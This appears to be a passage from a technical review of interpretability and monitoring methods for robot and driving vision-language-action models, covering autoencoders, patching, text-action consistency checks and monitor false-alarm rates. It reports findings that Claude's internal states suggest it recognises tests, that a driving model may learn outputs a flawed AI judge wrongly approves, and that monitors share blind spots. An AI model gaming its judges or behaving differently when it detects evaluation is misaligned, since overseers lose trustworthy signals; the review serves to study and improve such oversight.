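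Even within one model, the effect of averaging can depend on the kind of information. Averaging preserved X-VLA's movements in the main comparison, but it did not preserve the model's goal signal. The goal edit worked in 50 of 90 episodes, but in only 14 when the researchers averaged it over the instruction's positions.

Models that produce movements as tokens have a different weakness, because a small error in reconstructing their internal states can make them fail. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced internal states in the original OpenVLA with autoencoder reconstructions. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins. At one middle layer, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. A tiny error can move a command into the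 wrong bin, and later commands build on that error. The robot often stalled, and because the camera image then stayed the same, it never recovered. In π0.5, which outputs continuous numbers, similar autoencoders kept the success rate above 95% at every layer tested.

Variance explained is therefore a poor measure of whether a reading has captured the information the robot needs. Letting the robot act on the reconstruction is a better test.

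### Tying features to events

Jin and colleagues wanted to interpret features without relying on words. Their method, published in May 2026, uses events in the robot's movement instead:

1. A program reduces the gripper's path to a few key moments, choosing the fewest points that keep straight lines between them close to the real path.
2. It groups similar moments from different attempts at a task, using camera images, the state of the arm and gripper, and how far the task has progressed. It keeps groups that occur in at least half of the attempts.
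3. It scores each feature by whether its activity spikes, rises or falls at these moments.
4. The researchers set a high-scoring feature to zero and measure how often the robot still succeeds.

They compared features chosen this way with random features and with features that were highly active throughout the task. The ranges below cover four layers.

| Part of the model | No change | Event features removed | Highly active features removed | Random features removed |
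|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language backbone | About 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | About 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

Each figure is an average over three or five features, removed one at a time. In OpenVLA, the event features mattered more than features that were simply very active, which suggests that timing helps identify important features. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so timing didn't help identify the important ones. In both models, event features chosen for one task were about as important for other tasks. These features probably contribute to movement in general rather than representing one event.

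Changing a feature slightly can reveal more than removing it completely. In π0.5, increasing one action-expert feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher on average, and all 20 attempts still succeeded. In another task, changing a different feature raised the bowl by 6.1 cm, and all 30 attempts succeeded. However, this second feature came from the random sample, so the ranking had not identified it as important.

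Jin and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in the last layer of the action expert left the gripper further from the requested chips, but they could not reliably make it approach the other colour. They limited the strength of the changes because a poorly chosen strength can cause large, dangerous movements.

The method finds only events that change the gripper's path, so it may miss a cup slipping while the gripper keeps moving smoothly. A vision-language model can label a group of moments "release", but that label describes what the robot was doing at the time, which may not be what the feature stands for.

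### Where instructions affect the movement

The October 2026 study *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* used patching to find where language influences the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word, reversing a direction (such as "right" for "left"), naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and removing the instruction.

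Patching every layer separately is slow, so the study mainly used *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect from a slope:

estimated effect = (original activity − changed activity) × slope at the changed activity

This estimate works if the network's response is roughly linear. Suppose a unit affects the movement only when its activity is above 0.5, and its activity is 1 with the original instruction and 0 with the changed one. The slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero, even though restoring the original activity would change the movement.

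The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with real patching for GR00T, but only 0.09 for π0.5. The largest discrepancies occurred where the estimate had the wrong sign. In several layers, the real effect was between −0.05 and −0.35, while the estimate was slightly positive, at most about 0.001. A shortcut that works in one robot model can therefore fail in another that also outputs continuous actions.

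In GR00T, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers. Naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym, so the model seems to depend little on whether the named object is present. Reversing a direction strongly affected the model's output but hardly changed the overall pattern of similarities between its internal states, so someone who looked only for large changes in activity would have missed the effect.

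The study compared each predicted action with the original demonstration, and no robot carried out the actions. If the instruction was changed from "left" to "right" and the model correctly went right, this would therefore count as an error. The results show that words influence the predicted movement, but do not establish that the model understands them. They are compatible with Grant and colleagues' finding that a robot may succeed without an instruction, because a change in the predicted movement may be too small to make the task fail.

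### Carrying interpretations from one format to another

Researchers can still interpret some parts of robot models through words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, identified neurons by the words whose probability they would raise if they acted directly on the output, then fixed the activity of chosen groups in OpenVLA. Across ten simulated tasks, the gripper moved 27.7% further on average when "fast" neurons were fixed than when "slow" ones were. The effect ranged from almost none to large, depending on the size of the group and the strength of the change.

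This method suits OpenVLA because its output vocabulary contains both words and action tokens. π0.5's action expert outputs continuous numbers, so it has no list of words to compare its neurons with.

Neurons that the method matches to clear words may still have no effect on the model's actions. Grant and colleagues matched 40% of the neurons in the last layer of π0.5's backbone to verbs such as "pick" and "push". But Jin and colleagues note that π0.5 discards that layer's final output once it has stored what the action expert will use. These neurons contribute only to the discarded output, so they could not affect the robot's movement in such a setup.

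Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied feature labels from text to images. Their method, VISTA, starts with a language model that already has a sparse autoencoder with named features. A small trainable network, the projector, converts an image encoder's output into vectors for the language model. Training penalises the projector when the autoencoder reconstructs those vectors poorly. An image patch showing a dog should then activate the existing "dog" feature.

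On average, this tripled the rate at which the most active features matched something in the image. The test was lenient, since another AI model had to approve only one of the top three labels. Steering provided a stricter test. When the researchers replaced an object in 100 images by adding a text feature to the relevant patches, in 59 cases the model described the new object without inventing other details. The figure was 47 for removing an object. In one example, removing a cat from a couch led the model to describe a person sitting there.

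These results required an image encoder that keeps information about an object in the patches where the object appears. The patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within the object's bounding box 93% of the time with the DINOv2 encoder, compared with 20% for CLIP, which learns to match whole images with captions.

VISTA changes the model so that the labels fit, rather than translating the codes of an existing model. Without the extra training, image vectors in one family of language models fit the text features only in late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B they didn't fit in any layer. Kravets and colleagues also note that a text dictionary can name only what it has features for. It may have a feature for "cup", but it is unlikely to have one for every grip that suits a cup.

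Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models, so that each entry stands for the same thing in all of them. Grant and colleagues describe two such methods, Universal Sparse Autoencoders and SPARC, which share part of the autoencoder or require the models to use the same set of active features. With mixed data, a dictionary often learns separate features for the same concept, such as one for cups in images and another for cups in text. To discourage this, some researchers randomly hide one kind of input during training.

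Grant and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each robot model and left shared ones for future work. One of their results suggests that sharing would be difficult. A dictionary trained on X-VLA's first layer explained 99% of the variance on the simulated tasks used to train it, but only 34% when X-VLA controlled a different robot arm. Dictionaries for the middle layers did no better on that arm than guessing the average activation. Sharing a dictionary between models that produce actions in different ways may be even harder than reusing one across two robots controlled by the same model.

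### Translating activity into text

An activation-to-text translator has no fixed list of features, so it can describe unexpected content. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such translators for Anthropic's Claude models. A *verbaliser* turns an activation vector into a short text, and a *reconstructor* is trained to recover the vector from the text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the vector.

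The researchers first trained both parts on summaries of the text that had produced each vector. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that led to better reconstructions. They measured the result by

variance explained = 1 − (mean ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average vector. This rose from 0.3–0.4 after the summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end.

The reward doesn't require the text to be true. The verbaliser could write "blue" for red, as in the red-blue swap, and the reconstructor could undo the mistake. The initial training on summaries and a penalty for writing too differently from the starting model both make such a private code less likely.

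The researchers therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme about a carrot and a starving rabbit. The translator's description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written that word. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house", but this kind of steering worked only about half the time.

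A description of a model's internal state can also lead researchers to evidence outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

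Descriptions of beliefs that the model never expresses are harder to verify. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports that the verbaliser described Claude as recognising a test on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that such descriptions became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic. Both results would be expected if the verbaliser detects the model's suspicion. But the verbaliser is itself a language model, and it might infer from the topic that a text looks like a test even if the original model had not.

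The translator also invents details. Given a text about a dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means.

The same method would be difficult to use on a robot's action expert. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, but an action expert can't produce text, so the verbaliser would have to be a separate language model not trained on motor activity. A good reconstruction might also require a long list of numbers instead of a readable sentence. In π0.5, autoencoders that explained over 95% of the variance could still lose the movement, so a score of 0.6–0.8 would be weak evidence that the text had captured it.

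Researchers already use translators on language models, for example to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring what they write may miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activity directly.

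## Testing whether the parts of a system agree

An engineer who can't fully interpret a planner or an arm controller may still be able to check whether the two agree. If the subtask is "pick up the red cup", the hand should move towards the red cup, and if someone changes "red" to "blue", the hand should change course. Such checks need only a few observable facts about each part.

### Translating there and back

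One check is to translate a state into another format and back, then compare the result with the original. This needs no labelled examples. A large difference shows that at least one translation distorts something, but a small difference is much weaker evidence that both are accurate, because their errors can cancel out, a problem that also affects the cycle losses used in training.

Round trips are better for testing an experimenter's own procedure. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace the reasoning that driving models write before they choose a path. They first converted each model's own reasoning to text, re-encoded it and put it back. The round trip made no difference in 24 experiments, so any change after a real edit had to come from the edit.

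Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, made a similar check on a robot-arm model, at a single moment of one task. The arm's first command changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of its largest movement component. Their procedure had duplicated the markers around the text, which may have caused the change. The procedure could therefore also have caused part of some effects they measured later.

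*Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) questions the assumption that a model which reproduces a movement closely also preserves the link between the movement and the words for it. For example, touching a cup and pushing it may differ only in the last centimetre of the hand's path. An encoding accurate to about a centimetre could turn one into the other and still have a low average error.

### Comparing a stated subtask with the movement

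When a robot writes down its next step, engineers can compare the text with what the robot does. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Helps Action* for DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that writes a short text before every ten commands. Whenever the text mentioned grasping or releasing an object, they measured how far the gripper's fingers moved during those commands. The fingers moved more than 2 mm in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they hardly moved.

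The arm may need several sets of commands to reach an object before grasping it, so the cases without movement aren't necessarily failures. Contradictions between the text and the movement are harder to explain. When the text mentioned a release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes where a driving model's text clearly specified going left or right, and checked which side its planned path ended on.

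| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Distance between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo R1 | 59 of 121 scenes (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) | 0.01 m |

NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The measure may be partly responsible. The models' texts include small manoeuvres, such as nudging left around a stopped truck, and a car that does this on a road that bends right will still end up on the right.

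Timing can also produce apparent disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues compared the speed change described in the text with the one the model commanded. For Alpamayo 1.5, the two matched 13% of the time when the car was 10–20 m from a stopped car in its lane. They attribute such drops in agreement to early braking, which left the car crawling while the text still called for it to slow down.

Engineers can also make the comparison before the robot moves. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write a subtask, propose ten action sequences and simulate the result of each. GPT-4o checked whether the final simulated image showed the subtask completed, and the robot carried out the first sequence that passed. The robot succeeded on 94–97% of attempts at familiar tasks. With an unfamiliar background and camera angle, it succeeded on 45%, over 17 percentage points more than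 the next best method.

Wu and colleagues made their predictions with copies of the simulator they used for the tests. A physical robot would need a learned model of the world, which would make mistakes of its own. The method also can't help if none of the ten sequences would work.

### Training language and movement to match

Several research groups have tried to train models so that what a model writes agrees with what it does. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes CoRAct, which trains a robot model to carry out the movements and reach the image positions specified in its own text. The average difference between the stated and actual movement fell from 0.401 to 0.171 cm, and the gripper did what the text specified in 91.8% of cases, up from 69.8%.

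In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) used a separate model that learned from human descriptions of an arm pushing coloured blocks to score how well a subtask fits an image and a movement. A planner and a low-level policy then proposed several pairs of subtask and movement, and training made the planner favour the subtask from the highest-scoring pair. The error in the movements hardly changed, going from 0.164 before this training to 0.163 after it. The subtasks shared fewer words with human ones, and their score on a standard measure of overlap fell from 0.111 to 0.063. However, Wulff and colleagues compared subtasks and movements separately with human examples, so these scores don't show whether the two came to agree better.

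Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a checker called Pinocchio for a driving model. The model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names a decision such as "yield" and then outputs a path. The checker compares five pairs:

1. The camera image and the description
2. The description and the justification
3. The justification and the decision
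4. The decision and the path
5. The justification and the path

An output counts as consistent only if all five pairs match. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 27.7% of outputs were consistent after the model had learned from demonstrations. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. Adding the checker's judgements to the reward raised it to 61.4%, but the path error was about 4% larger than with training for accuracy alone.

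The improvement was less clear in unusual situations. Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The new model's text and path both responded properly in about five scenes, compared with about three for Alpamayo 1.5.

### Changing one part and watching the others

Agreement between a model's text and its movement doesn't show that the text influences the movement. A red light could separately cause the model to write "stop" and to brake. Foutter and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for the text to play a part in the model's choice of action. Researchers can test for this influence by changing only the text and checking whether the movement changes, as they do with a network's internal activity.

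Nguyen and colleagues did this with ORION, whose text and commanded speed had matched in 74–100% of cases. They took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at other moments. This shortened the predicted path in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 m on average. Shuffling the words at random had almost the same effect, and replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 m. The text therefore affected ORION's driving, but not through its meaning.

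Alpamayo 1.5 had lower agreement, but it responded to the meaning of the inserted text. Text about a pedestrian shortened its predicted path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. When a pedestrian was near the kerb and false text stated that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped without the inserted text. The text did not override a stopped car filling the lane, apparently because that obstacle was too conspicuous. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo in a simulator unlike its training data, which probably made it rely on text more than it normally would.

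Any change of wording may shift a path slightly, so Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of meaning = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase

For Alpamayo 1.5, edits that changed the meaning of the text had 14–19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. On the same scale, AutoVLA and ORION responded mainly to missing or meaningless text (about 16% on average) and much less to a change of meaning (about 3%). AutoVLA's text and path may therefore agree so often on left and right because the driving instruction it also receives affects both.

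Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove an object that the text had given as a reason. The new text never mentioned the missing object, but the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) described changes to scenes in words, for example by asking what would happen if a light were red. Across the models tested, accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the planned paths.

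Even a modest effect of text on driving may matter. Karnik and colleagues used a second network to guide Alpamayo 1.5 towards correct reasoning as it wrote. In 300 difficult simulated scenes, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. They had selected these scenes because the original model drove badly in them, so it might have done better on a second run even without guidance. But choosing the best of four finished texts did not reduce collisions in the same scenes, which suggests that the guidance helped. These results mainly concern braking, so Alpamayo's text may influence its speed more than its direction.

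Two groups reached different conclusions about DeepThinkVLA. Trinh and colleagues tested it on ten tasks that share one scene, so only the language determines the goal. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts per condition.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
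| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning made up more than half of the drop in success. Karnik and colleagues, by contrast, always kept the instruction correct. In 100 attempts per condition, their robot succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish instead and 91% with no reasoning. These differences were not significant.

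The results are compatible if the text matters mainly when nothing else identifies the goal. In the other groups of tasks that Trinh and colleagues tested, where the scene gives more clues, wrong reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues' test was too small to detect an effect of that size.

Researchers can also remove reasoning instead of changing it. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes forcing a robot model to act after only part of its reasoning and measuring how much the action differs from the final one. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that driving models trained without reasoning planned almost as well as those trained with it, but did much worse without information about the car's motion and route. Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model uses the text it writes.

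### Rules that link the parts

A designer who knows how two parts of a system should be related can write the relation down and have a program search for contradictions. *Equilibria in Heterogeneous Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems* (Brewka and Eiter, 2007) provides a general framework for this. A *multi-context system* consists of modules called contexts, each with its own logic and stored facts. A *bridge rule* adds a fact to one context if certain facts hold, or fail to hold, in others.

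An *equilibrium* assigns each context a set of beliefs that is acceptable given that context's stored facts and the facts that bridge rules add to it. If there is no equilibrium, the system is inconsistent.

Suppose a robot drops the red cup on the way to the shelf. The planner recorded the job as done when it sent the command, but the map comes from the camera and still shows the cup on the table. In the planner, *c* is the cup, and on the map, *m* is the mark for it:

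```
Planner       On(c, shelf)
              On(c, shelf) → ¬On(c, table)

Map           Mark(m, table)

Bridge rule   planner: On(c, table)  ←  map: Mark(m, table)
```

Each module is consistent on its own. The mark on the map triggers the bridge rule, which adds On(c, table) to the planner. But the planner's own facts imply ¬On(c, table). The two can't both hold, so the system has no equilibrium, and the program reports a contradiction.

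The framework also has methods for tracing a contradiction. *Preferential Multi-Context Systems* (2015) describes a diagnosis as a set of bridge rules that would restore consistency if they were switched off or made to apply unconditionally. In the example, switching off the rule restores consistency but leaves the planner with a false belief about the cup. *Advancing Multi-Context Systems by Inconsistency Management* (2011) states the underlying assumption that the fault lies in the exchange of information. Here the fault lies in the planner's record, which the robot can discover only by looking at the shelf.

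Bridge rules can also combine partial information. In an example from *Distributed Evaluation of Nonmonotonic Multi-Context Systems* (2015), Batman and Robin can each see only part of the Joker's position, and they find his exact square by sharing row and column information.

The method detects only contradictions that follow from the written rules. If no rule links colours, the planner may represent the cup as red while the vision system classifies it as blue, and the program reports nothing. A neural network also needs a probe or another translator to supply facts such as Mark(m, table). If the probe is wrong, or *m* marks a different cup, the resulting contradiction is a false alarm.

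### How many alarms are right

False alarms are a problem for any checker that looks for rare events. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 steps, and in 20 of them the movement doesn't match the subtask. A checker catches 90% of mismatches and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps:

mismatches flagged = 20 × 0.90 = 18

sound steps flagged = 980 × 0.05 = 49

The checker raises 67 alarms, of which 18 (about 27%) are correct, and misses two mismatches. It is correct on 949 of the 1,000 steps, fewer than the 980 for a checker that never raised an alarm.

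Karnik and colleagues' monitor for Alpamayo 1.5 has similar error rates, though it compares the text with the scene rather than with the movement. It flagged 86.4% of wrong texts and 10.3% of correct ones. About 73% of its alarms were right, but only because 24.1% of the texts were wrong. If 2% had been wrong, it would have raised about 118 alarms per 1,000 texts, about 17 of them right.

The harm false alarms do depends on how the system responds to them. Pausing for half a second after each of the 49 false alarms would delay the robot by less than 25 seconds in total, but calling a person each time might lead that person to ignore the next call. In Karnik and colleagues' system, an alarm changes how the model continues its text. These changes corrected 76.1% of the wrong texts and spoiled 5.6% of the correct ones.

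A second checker can remove most false alarms. If it has the same error rates and examines only the 67 flagged steps, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 real mismatches and 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms. About 87% of the remaining alarms will be real mismatches, although the two checkers together will miss about four mismatches instead of two. This calculation assumes the checkers make mistakes independently. If poor light misleads both, the second may confirm most of the first one's false alarms.

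### When the parts share a mistake

Suppose the vision system mistakes a red bowl for the red cup. The planner writes "pick up the red cup" and the hand goes to the bowl. Translating the bowl's position into joint angles and back gives the correct position. The movement matches the subtask, according to the robot's vision system, and the hand changes course if someone changes "red" to "blue". Checking the bridge rules reveals no contradiction, because the map's label came from the same vision system. The robot passes all four tests but puts the bowl on the shelf instead of the cup.

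A checker trained on the planner's descriptions of past movements can learn to accept such mistakes, because some of those descriptions will call the bowl a cup. Foutter and colleagues trained Pinocchio on judgements by Google's Gemini model, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the pair. They also used Gemini to measure the improvement. The rise to 61.4% may therefore include cases in which the driving model learned to produce outputs that Gemini wrongly approves.

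The share of wrong texts a monitor catches can depend on which judge decides what is wrong. Karnik and colleagues trained a monitor on one AI model's verdicts, and it caught 86.4% of the texts that this kind of judge considered wrong. When a different AI model judged a sample of 100 scenes, the monitor caught 71.2% of the texts that model considered wrong.

Better evidence comes from measurements that don't depend on the part under test. A weight sensor in the wrist could distinguish a 300 g cup from a 500 g bowl even if the camera couldn't. The gap between the gripper's fingers shows whether it has closed, regardless of the text output. A person can also look at the shelf. A second camera helps less if the same network interprets both images.

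In Karnik and colleagues' study of DeepThinkVLA, steering raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but it did not improve task success. The simulator checked whether each task was complete, and the success rate over 1,509 attempts went from 78.86% to 78.26%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

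An outcome alone doesn't identify the faulty part, since a cup on the floor may result from a bad plan or a weak grip. It also comes too late to prevent the accident. Engineers can still use recorded outcomes to estimate how often a checker's alarms are right, if the recordings include the conditions in which the robot will work.
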